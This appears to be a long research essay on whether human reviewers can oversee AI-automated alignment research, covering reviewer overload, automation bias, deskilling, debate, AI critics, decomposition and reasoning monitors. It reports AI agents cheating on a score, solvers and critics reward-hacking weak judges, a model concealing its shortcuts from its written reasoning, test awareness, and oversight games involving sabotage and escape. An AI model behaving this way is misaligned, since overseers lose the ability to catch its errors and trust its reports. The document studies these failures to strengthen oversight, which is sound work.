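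Suppose a reviewer accepts 90% of sound proposals and 5% of unsound ones. If half of 1,000 proposals are sound, she accepts 450 sound and 25 unsound ones, so about 95% of the proposals she accepts are sound. If only ten are sound, she accepts nine of them and about 50 unsound ones, so only about 15% of the proposals she accepts are sound. She checks equally well in both cases, but the process that produced the second set yields far fewer sound proposals. This can happen even if checking a proposal is far quicker than writing one. An agent that learned what gets past her would lower the share of sound proposals further by raising the 5%.

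Christiano also thinks that fooling people is obviously easier than doing good work if the evaluation is short, but that doing good work soon becomes easier if the evaluation is long and well-informed critics can point out holes. This seems plausible for honest mistakes and shallow tricks, though it depends on how well the critics understand the subject. Another participant in the discussion estimated that cryptographers had spent perhaps ten times as much effort learning to recognise a good cipher as they had designing AES, a standard cipher. Alignment researchers may not yet have made the equivalent effort to learn how to recognise good alignment work.

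Leike conceded part of the objection. He thought unaided people were unlikely to reject every bad proposal. Accepting a bad proposal is worse than rejecting a good one, because agents can always write more. He hoped that people with AI help could check proposals better than people and AI could produce them.

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He writes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find it worse than it should be in ways he hadn't noticed. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that buyers don't see, and he expects people to get alignment research with the same kind of hidden defects. A reader replied that buyers still gain a great deal from products they couldn't fully evaluate or make themselves. Both can be right, because a safety assessment with one serious hidden defect may be worse than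 none, even though a disappointing fridge is usually worth having.

### How much of the problem could become crisp

If fuzzy judgement is the difficulty, researchers could try to rely less on it. By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever, partly because researchers had made progress measurable in several areas. *Alignment is not solved* describes automated auditing, which Leike calls the best available measure of alignment. One AI model puts another in a tempting situation, such as running a shopping assistant for the dark web, and a third judges how the tested model behaved. By this measure, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all improved greatly in the second half of 2025.

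The improvement is evidence that developers can correct faults they know how to test for, but it is weaker evidence about other faults. Anthropic reduced one kind of misbehaviour to almost zero, but it had made training data specifically to address it. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Leike reports that after Anthropic removed some data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 suspicious of tests, the model became both less suspicious and less misaligned. This suggests that test awareness didn't explain most of the progress.

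He says Anthropic spent much of 2025 on hard, fuzzy tasks and made little progress. He also says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, similarly wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that most current models are pretty well aligned.

Leike expects people to be able to follow the work of an AI researcher about as good as they are. But AI may not reach human level at everything at once. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, expects it to become much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify. An agent could then produce experiments and proofs beyond any person's ability while still judging poorly what they imply.

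In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) wants to make progress in auditing measurable. Richard Ngo, another researcher, objected that great science comes from new ways of seeing a problem, and that no score can compare these with the old ways. This objection is serious if alignment still needs a new way of seeing the problem, but less so for finding known kinds of fault, where a score can at least show which method finds more.

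Even there, people still have to make some fuzzy judgements, above all when they choose the score. A good score lets them make one careful judgement instead of thousands, but all the papers then depend on that judgement being right. Researchers would therefore do better to use several scores that could fail for different reasons, even if one seemed clearly the best.

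## How human review becomes nominal while the reviewer stays in place

Alignment research is hard to judge even for attentive, practised and unhurried reviewers, and reviewers may not stay that way. A reviewer who once caught serious errors can end up approving almost everything while keeping the same job title and authority. Her oversight is then nominal, although nobody decided to weaken it.

### More work than anyone can read

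If ten reviewers each spend 30 hours a week reading AI-written research, they have 300 hours in total. If the agents produce 50 items a week, each item gets six hours. If they produce 1,000, each gets 18 minutes, and giving each item six hours again would take 200 reviewers.

The table shows how this could affect the number of errors. The assumed rates are that a reviewer finds 80% of serious errors in six hours and 10% in 18 minutes, and that the AI makes a serious error in 2% of items in the first two cases and 0.1% in the third. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact values.

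| Per week | 50 items | 1,000 items | 1,000 items from a more reliable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 6 hours | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Flawed items | 1 | 20 | 1 |
| Flaws caught | 0.8 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Flaws missed | 0.2 | 18 | 0.9 |

When the volume rises to 1,000 items, 90 times as many flaws get through. The reviewers also catch more than twice as many as before, so a manager who counts only catches will think that review has improved. A much more reliable AI greatly reduces the number of missed flaws, but reviewers still miss more than four times as many as they did with 50 items. They could instead read 50 of the 1,000 items properly and approve the rest unread. If they picked those 50 at random from the less reliable AI's work, they would catch on average 0.8 of the 20 flaws, fewer than they catch by skimming everything.

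Some AI companies may already have had an increase this large. According to *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026), Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people spent the same total time reading code as they did in 2024, code that used to get an hour would now get less than 80 seconds.

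That is probably too pessimistic, because some code needs little review. The figure is also hard to interpret. Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or give the share of AI-written code that goes into use without human edits. The Decoder reports Anthropic's second-quarter figure as only eight times the 2024 level. Output might have grown more than fivefold in one quarter, but it seems more likely that the two figures measure somewhat different things. Even an eightfold increase would cut the hour to seven and a half minutes.

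According to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic warns in an amended filing that its models could advance faster than it can measure and evaluate them, partly because its data on the pace of progress arrive late.

Other sciences have a similar backlog. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% had a larger backlog of untested hypotheses than before, while about 25% had a smaller one. Hall cautions in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the survey may overrepresent frequent AI users because the scientists came from online panels.

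Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports that scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of them spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking AI output. The rest spend a quarter or less, which is at most about an hour and three-quarters a week for someone with the average saving. That might be enough time to check prose that AI has tidied, but it is hardly enough to check its data analysis.

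A backlog of untested hypotheses does little harm if people know they are untested. Using unchecked results as if they had been checked does more harm. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) calls this "verification debt", which builds up when people carry AI contributions into later claims or decisions without adequate scrutiny. Better models won't necessarily reduce it. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that such models can help with checking, but also produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well.

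In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of one recent task each, collected in 2025. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher ran the AI-written code to see whether it was acceptable. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned review by another person. A program can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing. Some researchers may have done more checking than they described, though they are unlikely to have forgotten a review by a colleague.

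*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) examined how 1,819 scientists used ChatGPT. The scientists followed up on its output after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. They may have checked much of the remaining output elsewhere, and some follow-ups might only have asked for shorter wording. So we can't infer from these studies how much AI-written research a second person reads before others rely on it. Anthropic's filing doesn't give that figure for its code either.

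### Why people stop disagreeing with a machine that is usually right

Having enough time doesn't help a reviewer who no longer expects to find errors. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012), in *Automation bias*, reviewed 74 studies of people using automated decision aids. In the studies whose results could be pooled, incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice. If doctors got 20% of cases wrong unaided, they would get about 25% wrong with incorrect advice.

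The effect can be much larger. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) had 27 radiologists assess breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%.

Deference to language models seems similar. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and their diagnostic accuracy was 73%, against 85% for those who got sound advice. All of them had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. The study had no untrained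 group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering the doctors' accuracy.

In these experiments the machine was often wrong. A good AI system's errors are harder for a reviewer to catch, because people are worse at spotting things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The targets were equally easy to see in both cases, but when they were rare, people gave up searching sooner because there was usually nothing to find.

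A reviewer also learns the wrong lesson from experience. Suppose one item in 500 has a serious flaw and she reviews ten a week. She will meet a flaw about once a year, and if she misses it she may never hear about it. If she approved everything without reading it for three months, there would be a 77% chance that none of those items was flawed. She would conclude, with some justification, that careful reading had been unnecessary.

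Much of this deference is reasonable, because the reviewer should overrule the machine less often as it improves. But if she always agrees with a machine that is right 99.8% of the time, she is also right 99.8% of the time. An organisation that judges her by her overall accuracy will rate her as excellent, even though she catches none of the machine's errors.

A reviewer may not notice that her review has become nominal. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers how confident they were in their evaluation of the AI's code. This confidence had no reliable association with the checks they reported, and was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task. *The Socratic PAUSE* warns that researchers who use AI may feel they understand more than they do. Asking reviewers whether they still read carefully is therefore a poor way to find out.

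### Losing the skill that review needs

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how automation affects skill, based on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator then has to handle the most abnormal situations with little recent practice even in ordinary ones. Bainbridge also noted that people can't monitor effectively for more than about half an hour when hardly anything happens.

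She also concluded that the first operators of an automated plant, having run it by hand, could rely on skills that later operators would never acquire. Today's alignment researchers likewise learned to judge experiments by doing their own. People who join the field now may spend most of their time reading what agents have done. The current quality of human review could therefore be a poor guide to its quality in ten years, even if the procedure stays the same.

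*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggests that even experienced people can lose skill quickly. The study followed doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres had introduced an AI system to highlight adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards.

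The size of the drop is quite uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers also did not assign patients at random. The centres became much busier in the same period, and the patients examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. The result also concerns doctors who suddenly have to work without AI, much like Bainbridge's operator who takes over. A reviewer who keeps the AI on has a different problem, but she still needs to notice growths that it doesn't highlight.

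In an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) compared how much programmers learned with and without AI. They had 52 programmers, most of them junior, complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. The programmers with AI finished about two minutes sooner, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. In a quiz afterwards, they scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for the others.

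The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill closest to what a code reviewer does. People who asked the assistant to explain things scored about as well as people without AI, while those who let it write the code scored badly. The quiz came right after a single session, so it can't show what happens over years of work, though it's hard to see why people would later learn more from code they didn't write.

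In a survey of its own staff, Anthropic found that engineers and researchers used Claude in 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. They also worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision". Using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that people may lose by relying on Claude. By the October filing, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions.

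Reviewers don't need every skill that AI replaces, just as people can use calculators well without doing long division by hand. Someone who reviews alignment research probably doesn't need to write code quickly, but she does need to notice when an experiment can't support its conclusion or a result looks too good. People have mostly learned to do this by running experiments that went wrong. Perhaps they could learn it just as well by reviewing flawed work, but they would need to see many flaws and find out afterwards which ones they had missed, and reviewers of a reliable AI system do neither.

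Loss of skill also increases deference. In the study by O'Brien and colleagues, less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. But both groups used nearly the same methods to check, so experience alone may not keep review thorough.

### Delay is visible and a missed flaw usually isn't

When a reviewer holds up a release for a week, her colleagues notice the delay the same day. If she approves a flawed release, the harm may come a year later, and perhaps nobody will connect it to her.

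Careful reading becomes harder to justify as the AI gets better. If one item in 500 is flawed, each item takes six hours to read, and reviewers have an 80% chance of catching a flaw, they spend 3,750 hours for each flaw they catch, or roughly two years of full-time work for one person. Stopping the release of a dangerous AI system would be well worth that time, but for nearly all of those two years the only visible result of the reviewer's work is delay. A manager under pressure to cut something could easily choose careful reading.

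Governments have relied heavily on human review despite these problems. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in areas such as policing and welfare. He found that the policies assume people can do this reliably, while most of the evidence suggests they can't. As a result, agencies can justify using faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them, because a person is formally in charge. This gives the public a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

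A nominal reviewer can be worse than none, because an agency that had to admit nobody was checking an algorithm might have to prove that the algorithm was good enough to run alone, or not use it. Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. The argument also applies to AI companies, which could accept weaker safety evidence on the grounds that people will review the agents' work.

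In Green's account, the front-line worker who approved a decision may take the blame if a failure becomes public. But this happens rarely and late, so the risk of blame probably influences her less than the pressure to clear a queue of cases. According to the Ford School (2025), Green has since cited overseers' tight schedules as one reason oversight fails. Policymakers still favor human review. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes it as the default safeguard in current American plans for AI in government.

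Human review can also change the system under review. *When a Human-in-the-Loop Amplifies the Risk of Misalignment*, a 2026 paper in a Hastings Center journal, considers language models that sort research proposals for ethics committees. The models rely on observable stand-ins for ethical principles, and committee members are supposed to judge what the stand-ins miss. But if developers use the members' feedback to improve a model, it may, like research agents trained on human approval, learn to produce what the members tend to accept. If a committee responds well to thorough-looking sections on consent, it will get more of them, whether or not participants are better protected.

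The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. But it does identify a way that review can decay even when the reviewer is neither tired nor careless. Her approval rate would rise while her standards stayed the same, which would look from the outside like real improvement.

### Settings where people kept catching errors

Human review doesn't always become nominal. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see an algorithm's risk score when they decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. For some time a technical fault made some scores wrong, and nobody told the staff. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's permission. Green also cites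 this study as evidence that staff overrode many of the errors.

The staff had information that the algorithm lacked. They had spoken to the caller, while the score came from administrative records, and they could also look up the family's history themselves. They could notice that a score didn't fit what they knew without finding the fault in the calculation. Many had also made these decisions before the county introduced the tool. A reviewer who sees only an agent's report on its own experiment has no separate source of information like the phone call. She could get something like it by examining the raw results before reading the agent's conclusions, but she has less time to do this as the number of reports grows.

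In a larger example, from breast screening, the AI reduced the workload. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other group, an AI assigned most X-rays to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, while doing 44% fewer readings and raising hardly any more false alarms.

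This doesn't contradict the experiment in which radiologists followed bad suggestions, because the Swedish AI's suggestions were usually right. The trial measured how well radiologists and AI did together, not how often the radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. Still, it shows that organisations can use AI to give people less to read. Screening programmes also learn about many of their misses, because an overlooked cancer often causes symptoms before the next appointment. If the radiologists became careless, the number of such cancers would rise and somebody could notice within a few years. Nobody gets a comparable count of the flaws that reviewers miss in safety assessments.

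The best example from alignment research is Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, in which researchers caught agents cheating on the score. The researchers were looking for cheating, had worked on the same problem themselves, and had only nine agents to supervise. They also had the correct answers, so they could confirm their suspicions. A large AI company could easily afford to run a hundred such experiments at once, but it would struggle to find a hundred teams of researchers to examine them as closely.

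## Methods that help a weaker reviewer judge a stronger researcher

A company that can't find a hundred teams of reviewers could still run extra AI models to help the reviewers it has. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods in which AI helps people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. In each method, AI does part of the checking and a person does the rest, so the method works only if the person can do their part.

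### AI critics

The simplest method is to have a second AI model criticise the first one's work. The human reviewer then checks the criticism instead of searching the whole program or paper for flaws herself. She must still be able to tell whether each reported flaw is real.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and AI-written code, although the AI sometimes reported problems that did not exist. The 2022 work also found that larger models were better critics, but their own output was harder to criticise. It is therefore unclear whether, as models improve, their critiques get better faster than their work gets harder to criticise.

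In their own experiment, Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. In three of five pairings of models, adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, compared with giving the judge only the solver's defense of its answer. In the other two pairings, it made no difference. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement rather than from further rounds of argument.

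The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge tested the critic's claims. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critique, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but people who defer to a machine behave in much the same way.

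The same may happen with human reviewers. In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI-written critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are close, but the reviewers who read the critique disagreed much less. The critique may have helped all four see the paper accurately, or it may have anchored them to one opinion. The trial covered only one paper, which is too few to tell. If the critique did anchor them, four reviewers who share it provide little more information than one.

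### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more elaborate method in 2018. It works like this:

1. Two equally capable AI systems take opposite sides of a question.
2. Over several rounds, each argues its case and attacks the other's.
3. A person who knows less than either of them decides who won.
4. If developers use the debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

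The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. It could also save the judge much of the reading. Suppose one system presents a calculation with 1,024 steps and the other says the result is wrong. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree, the mistake is in the second half, and if they don't, it is in the first. After ten such questions they disagree about a single step, and the judge has to check only that one.

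*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge needs to inspect very few bits of a debate to reach the right verdict, even on complex problems. But the theorem assumes that the judge reads those bits correctly. A person can check a step of arithmetic, though she may misjudge whether an honesty test is informative about the next model, even if that is the only point left in dispute.

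Early experiments with debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a text. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. Some of that gain probably came from debaters quoting the relevant passage. Such quotes wouldn't help a reviewer who already has all of an agent's data but doesn't know how to interpret it.

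Two newer experiments tested people's judgement of scientific facts. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half the participants held mainstream views of the disease and half were sceptics. Carro and colleagues asked 507 people about developments that most of them knew little about, such as mirror life. Both experiments compared debate with a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, right or wrong.

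| Experiment | Help the judges got | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The larger gain, from Carro and colleagues, is less convincing because their percentages imply that only about 90 people judged a debate alone. Those people started below chance, which may have been partly bad luck, and a group that size could reach 57.6% by guessing. Rahman and colleagues found a smaller gain, but it rests on 448 debate sessions and as many with the single adviser.

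Their results also show that a single persuasive adviser can mislead a judge who starts out right. When the adviser argued for the false answer, such judges were still right at the end in only 49% of sessions. Among people with mainstream views, judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of all sessions with a single adviser, against 9% of debates. Someone who reads only an agent's own report on its experiment is in the same position as a judge with one adviser. Debate may keep that reader from being talked out of what they already know, even if it teaches them nothing new.

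A company might want to replace the human judge with a weaker AI model because people are slow. Carro and colleagues tried several such models as judges, with inconsistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

Neither experiment used debaters trained to win, but *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) did. A model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the correct answers. When the solver trained alone, it learned to get wrong solutions approved, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic trained alongside it, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the solver alone, and then held steady. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

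The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections, which the judge found convincing, and it won almost every time. A 150-word limit solved this, but such a short limit also prevents a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such exploitation unless developers restrict the debaters. No person judged these debates. If one had, the debaters would have been under the same pressure to find her weaknesses, and developers can't stop debaters from using a weakness that the developers haven't discovered.

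### Chess players with lying advisers

In October 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane proposed testing this kind of judgement with chess. A weak player faces an opponent who would normally beat him, and gets advice from three players stronger than both. One adviser wants him to win, and the other two secretly want him to lose. The weak player stands for a human researcher, and the advisers stand for AI systems, some of them untrustworthy.

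*Deception Chess* reports the first game, from November 2023. The player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, the advisers were around 1500 to 1600, and the opponent was a chess program that Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. With a rating gap of 400, Alex could have expected to score about 9% of the points without help. He won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the lying advisers was the honest one.

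Alex concentrated on judging the moves and mostly ignored the question of who was lying. He found it much easier to tell whether a suggested move was good than to come up with one. Leike's plan for automating alignment research also assumes that judging is easier than producing, and here that was enough for Alex to win without identifying the liars. But suspicion made him avoid anything that looked risky, including a pawn advance near the end that the honest adviser correctly said would win easily.

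The liars' mistakes make the win less impressive. The liar Alex trusted most had given honest advice early on to gain his confidence, but the opponent collapsed before he could exploit that trust. On move 21, the same liar made up a danger to Alex's queen to scare him off the move all the advisers thought was best. The danger was real, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake.

In the second game the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. He lost, and his decisive mistake was capturing a rook, which one liar recommended while the honest adviser insisted it was a blunder. The player was short of time and sometimes confused about the notation. He also couldn't follow more than a move or two of analysis, so the honest adviser had to argue from general principles, which the liars could do just as well.

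Zane never organised a third game. One win in two games gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 99% for the chance of winning. Nobody played comparison games with the same player and three honest advisers, which would show how much the lying mattered. The games are more useful as examples of how a judge can go wrong.

In *AI debate*, from the same month, Richard Willis wrote both sides of an argument about the best move in a position, one honest and one deceptive, and invited readers to choose. Three readers explained their choice in detail, and all three picked the worse move, although the two moves were fairly close in strength. One had initially agreed with the honest side but changed his mind because its analysis ran too many moves ahead for him to check, which made it look like a trick.

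The same reader then questioned two advisers, one honest and one lying, about another position. He trusted the liar, with 75% confidence, and chose a move that turned a winning position into a losing one. He had set traps for both advisers but never asked the honest one about the line that refuted the liar's move. The honest adviser couldn't raise that line itself because Willis's rules let advisers answer only the reader's questions. It could have done so in a proper debate, where advisers can answer each other, though the reader said the refutation was still unclear to him six moves in.

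A true argument that is too long to follow can thus look worse than a short false one. Honest advice may also look suspicious for simpler reasons. Chris Land, who proposed another version of the game in January 2024, says that against a reasonably strong opponent almost any human advice seems deceptive, even when nobody intends to deceive.

### How success falls as the gap grows

The second chess player lost, and the gap in skill between him and his advisers was wider. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect of such gaps, using AI models of different strength in two opposing roles. One player, the Guard, tries to keep control or find the truth, and the other, Houdini, tries to get past it. The researchers rated every model in each role on the Elo scale used for chess players, and compared these ratings with the models' general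 ability.

The estimates below are for a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard must do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

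At this gap in ability, the Guard has almost no useful judgement left in any of the games. Debate seems far ahead because a judge would score 50% by tossing a coin. More encouragingly, more capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did judge better. In the backdoor game, by contrast, extra ability helped the attacker more than the Guard. Stronger models were more likely to write sabotage that worked, but they were no better at hiding it.

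The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to human reviewers. All the players were AI models told to deceive or to guard, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from a real escape.

Engels and colleagues also asked whether oversight across a large gap in ability works better in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, much as each agent in automated alignment research helps assess its successor. The method works only if every stage succeeds. The table applies their formula to a gap of 400 points, assuming that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability.

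| Guard's advantage over an equally able Houdini | One stage | Two stages | Four stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Oversight in stages, where each model oversees a stronger one, helps only if catching a problem is easier than hiding one when both sides are equally able. Otherwise each extra stage mainly adds another chance to fail. Where stages do help, people need to be able to oversee only the first and weakest model, but they then depend on each model to oversee the next.

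### Splitting a judgement into parts

With decomposition, someone who can't tell whether a safety assessment is right could split the question into smaller ones, have AI agents answer them or split them again, and check the answers that are simple enough. The answers are then combined to answer the original question. In one version, iterated amplification, developers train a model to match what a person achieves with such help, then use that model to help her with harder questions.

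The reviewer must be able to judge each part and must know that the parts together cover the whole question. Even a low error rate matters when there are many parts. If she judges each of 20 parts correctly 95% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she gets all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that every part of a safety assessment will be simple. For example, one part might be judging whether an experiment on a model deliberately given a fault is relevant to whether the next system is scheming, and how relevant it is. Experts could disagree about that too. Existing methods are based on the assumption that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. Splitting the assessment is still worthwhile if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether this is true in alignment research.

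The other difficulty is combining the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so one faulty step is enough to reject it, and a judge who has checked the disputed step knows the outcome. A safety assessment instead combines probabilities, and the total can be far too confident even when every part is sound, as with the ten papers that shared an assumption. Neither debate nor decomposition handles this satisfactorily yet.

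Bowkis and colleagues also mention simpler ways to improve human judgement, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully, or requiring agents to point out their most important decisions. They think these are worth doing but probably not enough.

### Teaching the reviewer

People have to make some judgements whichever method they use, so another approach is to improve their judgement. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for patterns in its internal activity that corresponded to chess ideas. They kept the ideas that another program could learn from examples and that didn't seem to occur in human games.

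Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and attempted new positions. All four improved, though the sample is very small and some of the improvement could have come from practice with such unusual positions. Still, the study is a rare demonstration that people can learn from a superhuman system something they hadn't found in centuries of play.

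The pupils were among the best players in the world, so a person may need a lot of skill to benefit from the method. Learning to find AlphaZero's moves is also different from learning to catch its mistakes. In the weighted average of human and machine estimates, teaching makes the person's errors smaller but may also make them more like the machine's. A reviewer who learned everything she knows from the system she reviews could become a better researcher without getting better at catching its mistakes.

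Alignment reviewers also need to learn what thousands of papers found. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an agent periodically write a few new pieces of research designed to capture the findings of a large body of work. A second agent would read only those pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The score would rise with the accuracy of these predictions, and developers could train agents to increase it. Reviewers could then read a handful of papers closely and would have fewer connections between pieces of evidence to consider.

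Nobody has shown that this works. The score would reward faithfulness to the original papers, so if they all made the same mistake, a condensation with a perfect score would repeat it. The score would also measure how much another agent learns, and an agent might learn a lot from a text that no person could follow. Testing whether people can make the same predictions would take longer but would fit the purpose better.

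### Reading the machine's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives a reviewer something to check besides the finished report. If an agent writes that it will look up the test answers, the reviewer doesn't have to work out from its results that it cheated. This works only if the reviewer can follow the reasoning and the reasoning reflects what the model actually does.

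Training can easily make a model's written reasoning less reliable for reviewers. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run whose penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have seen a great improvement, but much of it came from the model no longer mentioning its shortcuts. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

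Researchers can also look for what a model doesn't write down. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools.

These translations would suit a human reviewer because she could read them without understanding the network. But she has no independent way to check whether a translation is accurate, and one that leaves something out can read as smoothly as a complete one. Lindsey's team says the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, they are more useful for finding what to check than for confirming that no further checking is needed.

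## Whether people can keep control of aims and decisions without matching the machine's skill

Whichever method of AI help a reviewer uses, she still has to judge part of the machine's work. Some people think this worry about skill is misplaced. Patients, shareholders and ministers all rely on experts who know far more than they do, and they still decide what they want and when to stop. People might stay in charge of AI research in the same way. The argument has three premises:

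1. The aims of the research come from people.
2. Choosing an aim doesn't take more technical skill than the machine has, or even as much.
3. Whoever chooses the aim and can refuse the result stays in charge.

### Choosing an aim and measuring it

People still set the main aims of AI research, but increasingly with a machine's help. A researcher who asks an agent for five promising questions and picks one makes the choice herself, but the agent has already excluded every other question. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will compete with human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams outperform people working alone but their output expresses different values, important work could gradually move away from what people want, even with a person on every team.

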